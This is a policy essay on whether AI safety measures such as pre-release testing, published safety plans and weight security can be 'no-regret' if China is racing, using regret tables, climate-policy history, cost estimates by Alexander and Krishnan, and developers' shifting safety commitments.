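# Whether any AI safety measure is free of regret when a rival may be racing

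## What "no-regret" means and where the idea came from

In debates over American AI policy, a "no-regret" measure is a safety measure that its supporters think is worth adopting whether or not China is racing. Racing means accepting extra risk to try to reach the most powerful AI before a rival. Suppose the United States government can require developers to safety-test every powerful new model before release. The test might catch a dangerous flaw, but it would take, say, six weeks, and that delay may matter if China is racing. The government does not know whether China is racing, but it could adopt a measure that is right either way without finding out.

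Critics answer that no safety measure is free of regret, because each one uses time, computing power, staff or political attention that a country in a close race would want for something else. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "no regret" means, and people use the phrase in at least three ways.

### Regret in a two-by-two table

In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, regret is the gap between what a choice yields in a given situation and what the best available choice would have yielded there. The numbers below are only illustrative and show each outcome's value to the United States, from 0 (disaster) to 100 (the best possible result).

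| | China is racing | China is not racing |
|---|---|---|
| Require the test | 50 | 90 |
| No test | 55 | 70 |

If China is not racing, the test catches flaws and the lost weeks do almost no harm. If China is racing, the delay does slightly more harm than the flaws would have. Each regret is the highest number in a column minus the number for the option chosen. Requiring the test has a regret of 5 if China is racing and 0 if it is not. Going without the test has a regret of 0 if China is racing and 20 if it is not.

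One choice dominates another when it is at least as good in every situation and better in at least one. A government can then reject the dominated choice without estimating any probabilities. Neither row of the table dominates the other. Requiring the test gives the better result only in the right column, where China is not racing, so a government that goes by expected value has to estimate how likely a race is. With these numbers, it should require the test as long as the chance that China is racing is below 80 percent.

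A government may be unable to estimate that chance. For this situation, the statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule of minimax regret, which selects the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest regret is 5 with the test and 20 without it, so a government following the rule requires the test.

Abraham Wald, whose work Savage built on, had guarded against the worst outcome instead of the worst regret. In the table, the worst outcome is 50 with the test and 55 without it, so under Wald's rule the test should not be run. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, called Wald's rule untenable and gave the example of a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new ladder loses 1 unit of value. Using the old one loses 10 units if it breaks and gains 1 if it is sound. Someone who cares only about the worst outcome throws the old ladder away, however strongly an inspection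 suggests that it is sound. Likewise, an official who applied Wald's rule would refuse the safety test even after strong but inconclusive intelligence that China was not racing.

One drawback of minimax regret is that its answer depends on which options are compared. A third option might be for the government to have developers spend the same six weeks protecting their models from theft. If that is worth 60 when China is racing and 92 when it is not, the regret of requiring the test rises to 10 and 2 respectively, and the test is no longer the best option in either case. So a measure can look free of regret when the only alternative is doing nothing, but lose that status once somebody names a better use of the same weeks.

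Savage also proposed the rule for groups like juries, whose members share the same values but disagree about the facts. The columns can stand for two officials, one certain that China is racing and the other certain that it is not. The first thinks adopting the test is a 5-point mistake, and the second thinks omitting it is a 20-point mistake. The group adopts the test because doing so minimizes the largest loss that any member expects. Savage argued that when this loss is small, no member will feel that the group is making a serious mistake. Much of the political appeal of no-regret measures is that people who disagree about China can support them without settling the disagreement. Savage saw two weaknesses in the rule. It gives an opinion the same weight however few people hold it, and it gives members a motive to misstate their beliefs. An official who dislikes safety tests for other reasons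 could claim to be certain that the race is desperately close.

A choice can carry regret in this sense even if nobody ever discovers that another would have been better. The economist Giacomo Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, points out that the usual rule assumes decision makers later learn what the situation was. Bonanno instead models people who learn only how things went for them, and who feel regret only if they know they could have done better. In Bonanno's own example, which has three possible actions, this change alters which action the rule selects. This case is realistic for AI, because a government that delays a model and stays ahead may never find out whether China was racing, and its choice can still have been the worse one.

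### Three senses of "no-regret"

A measure is *strictly no-regret*, the most demanding sense, if nobody would wish it undone however events turn out. This amounts to dominance in a table with a column for every possible course of events. A measure is *no-regret on balance* if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs both if the rival is racing and if it is not. This sense allows averaging within each case, so it tolerates some bad outcomes. A *low-regret* measure may turn out to be a mistake, but only a small one.

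In the table above, the test is low-regret if 5 points counts as small. It is not no-regret on balance, because it does net harm if China is racing.

Suppose instead that a different test catches more serious flaws, which would do damage in a race as well. Suppose also that one race in ten is so close that the six-week delay puts China first. Without the test, the United States comes first in every case, but with a less safe system.

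| | Racing, very close (1 in 10) | Racing, not close (9 in 10) | Average if racing | Not racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require the test | 21 | 61 | 57 | 90 |
| No test | 55 | 55 | 55 | 70 |

The test now comes out ahead on average both when China is racing (57 to 55) and when it isn't (90 to 70), so it is no-regret on balance. It is not strictly no-regret or even low-regret, because in a very close race the government would regret it by 34 points. A supporter citing the averages and a critic citing the close race can both be reading the table correctly.

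The "on balance" sense is the one that lets a government avoid judging China's intentions. If the test is better on average whether or not there is a race, it is better at any probability of a race. The government still has to estimate how often a race would be close enough for six weeks to decide it, and how much harm the undetected flaws would do. Most of the disagreement is about these estimates.

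### From climate policy to AI policy

The phrase was used earlier in climate policy. Around 1990, scientists largely agreed that the planet would warm but not on when and where, and governments had to decide whether to act before they knew. On January 30, 1989, Secretary of State James Baker addressed the newly formed Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations-sponsored body that assesses climate science. He said that the world probably should not wait until all the uncertainties were resolved, but that the first steps should be justified on their own merits (Los Angeles Times, *40-Nation Environmental Panel*). Energy efficiency was the standard example, since it would cut both carbon dioxide emissions and dependence on foreign oil. GAO's *Global Warming*, a report by Congress's audit agency, described the administration's strategy in much the same terms and added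 that no agency was in charge of overall policy. In July 1991, Gray and Rivkin (1991) used the phrase in the title of a magazine article, *A "No Regrets" Environmental Policy*, which set out the administration's proposals.

In practice the policy consisted mostly of voluntary programs, according to *U.S. Global Climate Change Policy* (Parker, Blodgett and Yacobucci, 2010). In 1991 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that the United States could reduce or offset its emissions by 10 to 40 percent of their 1990 level at low cost or at some net saving. The administration forecast that emissions would grow by between 1.4 and 6 percent from 1990 to 2000 with its programs, and by 13 percent without them. They grew by 14.3 percent. The programs may well have paid for themselves, so this doesn't prove that anyone should regret them. But a government that does only what nobody could regret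 may do far too little, and the IPCC's chairman, Bert Bolin, had warned in 1989 that energy efficiency would not be enough.

Climate policy also had a rival problem. Some senators worried that emission limits would hurt American firms while developing countries accepted no limits. Parker and colleagues report that this worry eased partly because people believed emissions could be cut at almost no cost, and partly because the 1992 climate treaty was voluntary. The worry returned as that belief weakened and the economies of China and India grew.

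Climate economists settled on a formal definition, which appears in the IPCC's *No Regrets Options*, part of its third assessment report. A no-regrets option is one with negative net costs, meaning that its direct and indirect benefits at least cover the cost of carrying it out. By convention, those benefits exclude the climate damage it prevents. Economists disputed how many options would still qualify once every hidden cost was included. The IPCC also mentioned a broader definition, under which a no-regrets policy must not turn out to have closed off something better. This definition is close to the strict sense above, but the IPCC noted that researchers had not taken it up.

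Opposing camps used the label. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Greenhouse Policy Without Regrets*, a free-market program from 2000, applied it to removing government interventions that hindered cleaner technology. The paper argued that these reforms should be adopted "even if we have nothing to fear from climate change."

The climate convention would set a high bar if applied to AI. A safety test would have to recover its cost through benefits other than preventing catastrophe, such as more reliable products. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, came close to this standard in August 2026 when it asked that measures on automated AI research have low costs, or clear benefits, even if the risks prove small. Most people who apply the phrase to AI mean something looser.

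A forum in the United States Capitol on September 18, 2025 is a good example. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, convened it with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. About 80 people attended, from government, national security institutions, universities, industry and civil society, and they spoke on the understanding that nobody would attribute remarks to them. The organizers' account appeared in January 2026 as the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). It lists six options for the government:

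- define advanced AI by what it can do, and agree on warning signs
- build the government's own capacity to test AI systems and set safety standards
- plan for AI emergencies and rehearse them in war games
- set up channels through which AI developers can share information and report incidents
- create a coordination hub, modeled in part on the National Counterterrorism Center
- work more closely with allies, especially those in the AI supply chain

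The Federation singled out planning and war games as a possible no-regrets investment. Its conclusion also applied the label to clearer descriptions of AI capabilities, stronger channels to developers and better coordination between agencies. Government offices would do most of this work, so the list does not settle the harder question of whether a test that delays a release can be free of regret. The Federation also gave no cost estimates for these options, and agreement among invited participants is weak evidence that a measure costs little.

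The Federation of American Scientists defined no-regrets actions as steps that improve preparedness, awareness and institutional capacity "without requiring confident predictions about AI timelines or outcomes." The main uncertainty the participants had in mind was whether advanced AI would come soon or late. A rival's intentions are a separate uncertainty, and a measure that is no-regret under one may not be under the other. A compulsory six-week test might be worth having whether the most powerful systems arrive in two years or in fifteen, and still be a mistake if China is five weeks behind. War games are probably no-regret under both. The participants discussed China and cautioned against assuming a simple race, noting that Chinese policy put more weight on spreading AI through existing industries and that competition between companies was driving the pace. But they did not sort the six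 options by what China might do.

The main measures in the American argument apply mostly to developers and fall into five kinds. Testing means that a developer, or a public body such as the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, checks a model for dangerous abilities and behavior. Publishing safety plans means that the largest companies commit to stating openly how they will handle severe risks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two state bills that Scott Alexander discusses in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, are of this kind. Incident reporting requires companies to tell the authorities when a system has caused serious harm or come close to it. Safety research means devoting money, staff and computing power to understanding AI systems and keeping them under control. Security means guarding a model's weights, the learned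 numbers that make it work, against theft.

These measures use different resources. A test that must finish before release shortens a lead by weeks, while a published plan takes mainly staff time and safety research uses chips that could go to new models. Security costs money and is inconvenient, but it makes it harder for a rival to catch up by stealing.

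## The case that every safety measure costs something that matters in a race

The critics' case rests on opportunity cost, the value of the best thing that the resources spent on a safety measure could otherwise have bought. At its strongest, the argument runs:

1. Every safety measure uses scarce resources that could help the United States build the most powerful AI sooner.
2. In a close race, a small difference in those resources can decide which country comes first.
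3. Coming first is worth a very great deal.
4. So if China is racing, every safety measure might cause a very large loss, and none is free of regret.

This argument refutes the claim that a measure is strictly no-regret, because that claim fails if there is even one possible course of events in which the measure makes a developer lose the race. The measure could still be no-regret on balance, since a test that would make a developer lose a very close race can do more good than harm across all the races that might happen. To rule that out, critics have to show that the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit, which depends largely on how likely the delay is to decide the race.

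The first premise has exceptions, since security against theft can protect the American lead. The writer Rohit Krishnan accepts this in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, which sets out a detailed version of the criticism. But he adds that security protects the lead only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on stolen technology, that it does not seem to at present, and that American developers already spend heavily on security.

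Much of the argument's force comes from the third premise. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance." Pethokoukis (2026), in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled the first powerful language model in late 2022, with American efforts a year or two behind. Krishnan argues that losing would be permanent if AI becomes something like a god, but that if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, losing would leave the United States about where Europe is now, an unpleasant but bearable position.

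The critics' argument is weak in the first case. Another essay on Alexander's site, *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, points out that Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but the balance of power didn't change, and every developed country now has electricity. The opportunity-cost argument therefore works only if whoever comes first can stay first, which wasn't true of electricity.

### Compute, time and attention

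Testing whether a model is dangerous takes compute, because testers have to draw out the best it can do. The developer Anthropic set the amount at 1 percent of compute in the first version of its safety policy, from 2023. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company replaced this figure in October 2024 with a general requirement to match the effort of likely attackers.

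Safety measures also take up researchers' time. The same revision had Anthropic run its full set of tests after every six months of improvements instead of every three. The company had found that the shorter cycle made its teams run frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones and of better methods. The time therefore came mostly out of other safety work. A leader of the company's 2026 revision similarly wrote in the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety efforts. Even someone who does not care about the race can therefore regret a badly chosen safety measure.

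Safety measures can cause delay. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, adopted in April 2025, a model that reaches "High" capability in an area such as biological weapons can't be released until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Late safeguards therefore delay the release, but not necessarily research, since the developer can train the next model in the meantime. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, and a delay there could slow the research itself. Critics who worry about the race to build the most powerful system should care much more about delays to research than delays to release.

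Safety measures compete for political attention, because Congress and the federal agencies can deal with only a few AI questions at a time. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which polices chip smuggling to China, has about $50 million a year for that work, and experts consider that too little, according to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. A senator who spends a session on safety plans could have spent it on the bureau's budget. Alexander draws the opposite conclusion, because a senator who spends the session fighting safety plans also has less time to deal with smuggling.

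### Costs that do not appear in a budget

Alexander estimated that the safety rules under discussion cost 1 or 2 percent as much as training a model. Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's facts but not with the conclusion, arguing that such figures leave out how safety work affects the rest of an organization.

Krishnan's example is Facebook, where around 2,000 of the 80,000 employees work in the legal department. That is 2.5 percent of the staff, but Krishnan thinks the strain on the business is far greater than 2.5 percent. The same could happen in AI. Suppose a team of 100 runs ten-day experiments one at a time, because each result determines what to try next. The company then hires one reviewer, who takes a day to approve each experiment. The payroll grows by 1 percent, but the team now completes about 33 experiments a year instead of 36, so its research is 9 percent slower.

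Alexander's estimate made some allowance for this. Direct spending on tests was only about a tenth of a percent, and Alexander multiplied it by ten because people at AI companies said that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay. Krishnan accepts the resulting figure as an insider's estimate of extra expense, but thinks friction also limits how fast an organization can move, and that this effect could be much larger than the expense. Neither of them has measured it. The Facebook comparison is a good reason not to equate a department's effect with its share of the payroll, but it doesn't show how large that effect is. A legal department also handles lawsuits and contracts, which have nothing in common with a safety test. Krishnan also concedes that Facebook presumably thinks its lawyers prevent enough trouble to justify the slowdown.

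The effect on recruitment is even harder to measure. Krishnan doubts that the brilliant 22-year-olds AI companies want to hire would be drawn to a job with more compliance work. One reader replied that the strong researchers they knew, in safety and elsewhere, wanted to build advanced AI with some care and that many had moved to Anthropic, but admitted that this sample was biased. Both views are impressions, and safety rules may repel some recruits and attract others.

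Krishnan's next objection is that common-sense safeguards create a regulatory apparatus, which then expands. Krishnan cites financial regulation after 2008, aviation after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the Food and Drug Administration. Environmental law is another example. According to the Cato Institute's *Beyond Low-Hanging Fruit*, early pollution rules usually brought obvious benefits at modest cost, while recent ones have often been very expensive and sometimes done almost nothing for health. If this pattern holds for AI, the cost of a small rule includes part of the cost of the larger rules that follow it.

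Alexander accepts that activists start with small requests, but expects the next round, outside safety audits and location checks for chips, to add perhaps another 1 percent. Two of Krishnan's examples, financial and aviation rules, did expand, but they expanded after disasters, so a modest rule that prevents a disaster may limit later regulation. AI rules can also be withdrawn, as when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. A statute would be harder to remove, so the worry that rules will grow applies mainly to statutes, and an expiry date would partly address it.

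Krishnan's last point is that nobody can say whether safety rules would hurt the United States in general, because the answer depends on at least five uncertain variables:

- how quickly AI progress accelerates, especially if AI systems begin to improve themselves
- how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to make AI systems do what people intend
- whether one company, a few companies or many have the most capable systems
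- how much regulation slows developers down
- how long China needs to catch up

Five variables with four values each give 4⁵, or 1,024, possible worlds. Krishnan had Anthropic's model Claude assign probabilities and simulate these worlds, and offers the result as an aid to intuition rather than a forecast.

The essay's decision tree is more informative. In one scenario, AI systems improve themselves and the first country to reach superintelligence wins for good. If the race is close, safety rules that slow developers substantially are a disaster, but rules that add only a small overhead do no harm. If the United States has a durable lead, even a six-month delay might be acceptable. In another scenario, progress is gradual. With a lasting tenfold advantage in compute, rules on model developers would do almost no harm, but rules that reach the hospitals, schools and small firms that use AI,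 such as Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, could hold back the whole economy.

The tree shows that how much a country gives up by adopting a safety rule varies enormously with circumstances. Judging whether the rule is worth adopting also requires weighting each branch by its likelihood and its stakes. A hundred worlds in which a rule slows American AI by 1 percent may matter less than a single world in which it prevents a catastrophe. The first branch is also less certain than it looks. Another of Krishnan's readers argued that a country whose AI starts improving itself a few months early could still be overtaken by a rival whose AI improves faster, unless the leader used its head start to buy up the world's chips or otherwise block the rival.

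Krishnan gives some support to disclosing training data, protecting whistleblowers and having testers try to break a model before release. The essay advises people to stop arguing for or against safety regulation in general and to state which rule they mean and in which scenarios it helps. Krishnan is criticizing the phrase "no-regret" more than any particular measure.

### The older dispute over measures that seem free

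Environmental economists had a similar dispute in 1995, when Porter and van der Linde argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* that well-designed pollution rules push firms to invent better products and processes. The resulting savings, which they called innovation offsets, could cover or exceed the cost of compliance. After regulators made Dow Chemical close certain wastewater ponds, for example, the company spent $250,000 on a new process that saved $2.4 million a year.

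The standard objection is that if cutting pollution were profitable, firms would do it without a law. Porter and van der Linde answered that managers overlook many opportunities because they have limited attention and incomplete information. They pointed to Green Lights, a voluntary Environmental Protection Agency program that advised companies on saving electricity. Nearly 80 percent of the lighting upgrades paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies made them only after joining.

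Economists call it the energy-efficiency gap when firms and households pass up energy savings that look profitable. The companies in Green Lights may have overlooked profitable upgrades. Or the calculation may have left out real costs, such as managers' time and disruption to the business, that made the upgrades a worse deal than they seemed. Dow's engineers, too, might have saved more by working on something else.

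Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995) replied in *Tightening Environmental Standards* that offsets are special cases and tiny compared with the cost of controlling pollution. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* summarizes their figures as $102 billion in US spending on pollution control in 1992 and less than $2 billion in offsets.

Those figures make it hard to believe that environmental rules usually pay for themselves, though the case studies are good evidence that some do. Porter and van der Linde acknowledged that nobody had tabulated offsets broadly, and a collection of successes doesn't show how common they are. The debate continued, and *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (2013) credits Porter with inspiring two decades of research. Palmer and colleagues concluded that the value of a cleaner environment has to justify the costs of environmental programs, not that pollution rules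 were a mistake. Applied to AI, their conclusion supports the critics' suspicion of safety measures that supposedly have no drawbacks, but it leaves room for measures whose benefits outweigh their drawbacks.

The $10 bill poses a further problem for anyone looking for free AI safety measures, because developers already have a reason to do safety work that makes a model more useful. Krishnan thinks much of what people call AI safety is work of this kind, such as stopping a model from inventing facts, and that companies would just call it "product." A law requiring such work would place little burden on developers and change little of what they do. The rules that change the most are the ones developers would not have followed on their own, and those are also the most likely to impose a real burden.

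### Officials who act on the argument

Vice President JD Vance put the first premise in political terms at an international AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. He said the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025), but by building power plants and chip factories. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes him adding that this did not mean dropping every safety concern.

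On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The memorandum describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid use, along with contracting and hiring rules. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. The department must also be able to put the newest commercial models into use within 30 days of public release, so a six-week military safety test would miss the deadline unless it began before release.

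Hegseth's claim is stronger than the opportunity-cost argument, which holds only that safety measures require giving something up in a race. He judged that caution does more harm than going without it. The memorandum contains no estimate of either harm. It concerns how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, not how quickly American companies develop it, and it refers to "adversaries" without naming China. Abou-Elias and Hartung object in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* that the strategy measures success by how fast the military adopts new technology, not by whether the technology is reliable.

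The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes an exercise in which Harvard students debated the memorandum and three other administration documents. The side defending the strategy argued that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk, so an imperfect strategy today is better than a perfect one tomorrow. The other side replied that speed alone does not make a country secure, and that AI might outgrow the institutions meant to govern it. Both sides agreed that rapid development was crucial but disagreed about how much risk it could justify. That depends on the expected benefits and harms, so showing that a safety measure has a drawback can't settle it.

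### Companies whose safeguards depend on their rivals

Some AI developers' safety policies take competitors into account. OpenAI's policy lets it lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change publicly, the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

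OpenAI's reasoning here is more about the benefits of safeguards than their drawbacks. Once anyone can use a rival's unprotected model to help make a weapon, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm than before. A developer can therefore come to regret a safety measure even if its drawbacks stay the same.

Anthropic changed its policy more substantially. It had originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. On February 24, 2026, it replaced that commitment with a list of steps it plans to take whatever others do and a list of recommendations for the whole industry. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.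 Anthropic argues in the policy that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the company's commitments to delay models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research depend on its position relative to competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors at this level can make such a case, Anthropic will delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. The policy does not firmly commit Anthropic to delay in a close race against careless rivals, though the company says it would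 strongly consider a pause in other situations too.

The opportunity-cost argument predicts this pattern, in which a developer accepts delay when it is well ahead or when its rivals face similar burdens, and is reluctant otherwise. But most of the competitors these companies have in mind are other American companies. A federal rule covering all of them would remove much of the disadvantage each fears from acting alone, leaving only the disadvantage against foreign developers. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. So the companies' behavior is good evidence that safety measures set back a single firm in a race, but much weaker evidence that a common rule would set back the United States.

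### The charge that companies use the race to avoid regulation

Many people suspect that the race argument is an excuse. Transformer traces its use by technology companies to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. In 2024, a website funded by Andreessen's investment firm warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring developers to safety-test powerful models before release, would "let China take the lead on AI." The next year, the firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies they said would help China gain superiority in AI.

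Astral Codex Ten notes that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules cite the race with China but also want to sell it advanced American chips, which would shrink the American lead far more than the rules would. Krishnan agrees that some critics of AI safety argue in bad faith.

None of this makes the argument unsound. A company that would save money if the government dropped a test can still be right that the test takes six weeks. Whether resources are scarce, whether the race is close and how much coming first is worth don't depend on who points them out. Readers could also suspect Transformer's motives, since it discloses that its main funder is a foundation focused on global catastrophic risks.

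Motive does matter when outsiders have to take a company's word. The people who know how many weeks a test adds, or how many recruits a rule puts off, mostly work inside the companies, and officials have good reason to discount a company's claims about these effects when no records support them. Statements that go against a company's case deserve more weight. In February 2026, while explaining why it was loosening its commitments, Anthropic (2026) argued that stronger safeguards might be impossible without collective action. But it also acknowledged that it had already introduced a demanding set on its own, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, "at reasonable costs."

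## The case that the costs are too small to decide the race

One reply to the critics is that every safety measure costs something, but not enough to matter. On this view, a cost is decisive if it is large enough to change who comes first, and trivial if it is too small to have a real chance of doing so. A runner who stops to tie a shoelace loses a few seconds, which would decide a sprint but not a marathon in which the runner is ten minutes ahead.

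The critics assumed that a small difference in resources can decide a close race. Supporters of safety rules answer that the race is not that close and that the proposed rules require very few resources. If the supporters are right, the rules are low-regret, and they are also no-regret on balance if they prevent more harm than the small delay causes. They still aren't strictly no-regret, because nobody can rule out the two countries finishing days apart.

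### Alexander's estimate

Scott Alexander put numbers on this reply in the essay on Astral Codex Ten, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) carried on December 2, 2025. The rules in question were those of SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar federal proposal. Their most expensive demand is that the biggest developers test whether their models can do things like hack critical infrastructure or help create biological weapons. The calculation has five steps:

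1. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests on public models. Alexander put their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year, and raised the total to $25 million because companies pay higher salaries.
2. Training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion. At the lower figure, testing adds 0.1 percent.
3. Alexander multiplied this by ten to allow for complexity, personnel and delay, which makes 1 percent.
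4. The next round of rules might add another 1 percent.
5. The United States has about ten times as much computing power as China. If training costs 2 percent more, the same budget pays for a slightly smaller model, and the advantage falls to 10 ÷ 1.02, or about 9.8.

Most of these inputs are guesses. Alexander estimated the nonprofits' budgets and the price of GPT-6, took the tenfold allowance from conversations with people at AI companies, and admitted not knowing the details of the later rules. One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that one of those rules, location checks for chips, would require companies to re-engineer how they sell chips and run data centers, which would cost far more than 1 percent.

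An earlier estimate gave almost the same share from much smaller sums. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, priced a high-quality set of tests at about $235,000, which was 0.12 percent of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini and 0.3 percent of the $78 million for GPT-4. The similarity is weaker support than it looks because Wilson priced one set of tests, while Alexander priced a year's work by two organizations. Wilson also expected testing to become relatively cheaper as training runs approached $1 billion, but that will happen only if the tests don't grow along with the models.

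### What newer figures change

Alexander's price for a training run now looks far too high. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive known run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The data cover only some models and are quite uncertain, but the difference is very large. If a run costs $500 million, $25 million of testing adds 5 percent, and the tenfold allowance raises that to 50 percent, a substantial added cost.

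However, the cost of a year of testing should be compared with a developer's yearly spending on research compute, not with the cost of a single run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The rest went to things like experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released.

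A year's research compute is a better comparison. *The finances of AI*, a collection of estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion from July to September 2026, or almost $40 billion a year. Some of that goes to serving customers. Press reports cited by Epoch AI indicate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025, so research took about 60 percent of the total. If research still takes that share, it now costs Anthropic around $24 billion a year in compute, and $25 million is 0.1 percent of that. Alexander's percentage therefore still holds, although $25 billion is closer to the cost of a year's research than of one model.

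This argument holds only for the largest companies. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year, and $25 million would be 18 percent of that. A testing rule that is trivial for Anthropic could cripple a small developer, which is a good reason for the American bills to cover only the largest developers.

The tenfold advantage in compute is also overstated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of about 7. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world total, including compute it rents through the cloud, which would bring the ratio below 6. The correction makes little difference to Alexander's argument, because a 2 percent cost only reduces an advantage of 7.2 to 7.1.

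A more serious problem is that countries don't train models with their total national compute. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that the compute going to a single project is what matters. When it wrote, Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent and the Chinese company DeepSeek had barely 1 percent. In its scenario, China concentrates its compute in a national effort while American companies stay divided, and the United States is only three to six months ahead despite having five times as much compute. A 2 percent cost is no larger in that scenario, but the American lead it would reduce is smaller.

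### Does a share of spending measure lost time?

A 2 percent rise in training costs sets a country back by about four or five days. The compute used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate it grows by 2 percent in four or five days (ln 1.02 ÷ ln 5 = 0.0123 years). By comparison, Chinese models have lagged American ones by seven months on average, according to TIME.

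This argument works for measures that cost mainly money, but not for those that make people wait. Suppose a compulsory test costs $25 million, or 0.1 percent of the developer's research budget, and halts its research for six weeks. Compute grows by about 20 percent in that time, so the delay does as much damage as a 20 percent rise in training costs. Judging the test by its share of the budget therefore understates the harm by a factor of 200.

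Alexander's tenfold allowance is supposed to cover delay. In the comments on Krishnan's essay at Strange Loop Canon, Alexander argued that anyone who adds more for organizational friction is counting it twice. That is fair if the people Alexander consulted were thinking of all the friction. But one multiplier cannot suit every measure. A factor of ten may be too high for a published safety plan, which hardly delays anything, and is much too low for a six-week halt.

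A test that delays only the public release avoids most of this loss, because research can continue. Wilson similarly argues that the armed forces can get a model from its developer before the public does. Anthropic was already supplying Claude to intelligence and defense agencies through Palantir and Amazon in 2024, and US Africa Command had bought OpenAI technology from Microsoft. A test before public release therefore need not reduce any military advantage the United States has. It could still delay the military if officials waited for the public version, or if the rule also barred developers from supplying the government until the test was finished.

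### Do many trivial costs add up to a decisive one?

Alexander also raises this objection. The estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten, so that a measure costs 10 percent, and there may eventually be ten such measures. The table shows what would happen, starting from a compute advantage of 7.2 and assuming that American training compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year and China's progress does not change.

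| | Equivalent rise in training costs | Time lost | Compute advantage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's estimate | 2% | 4–5 days | 7.1 |
| Ten measures at 1% each | 10% | 23 days | 6.5 |
| Six weeks without research | 20% | 6 weeks | 6.0 |
| Six months without research | 124% | 6 months | 3.2 |
| Ten measures at 10% each | 159% | 7 months | 2.8 |
| A year without research | 400% | 12 months | 1.4 |

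If each safety measure causes the delay Alexander estimates, ten of them would add up to about three weeks, which would matter only in a very close race. If each delay were ten times longer, the total would be seven months, which is as long as the average lag of Chinese models. Individually trivial delays can therefore add up to a decisive one, and whether they do depends heavily on an estimate that nobody has checked closely.

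Alexander answers by comparing safety rules with chip exports. In projections by the Institute for Progress, the United States adds 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggles chips, but only about twice as much if it allows sales of advanced chips to China. This is a good reason for people worried about China to focus more on chips. But it doesn't solve the adding-up problem, because safety rules that lose seven months still lose seven months even if another policy would lose more.

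The total delay also depends on how the measures are scheduled. Two six-week tests take six weeks if they run at the same time and twelve if one has to follow the other. Even tests that could run at the same time may have to wait their turn if they need the same few specialists. Legislators who consider only whether each new rule's delay is trivial could approve any number of rules, so they should also ask how much delay the existing rules already cause. They could set a limit on the total delay and require new rules to fit within it.

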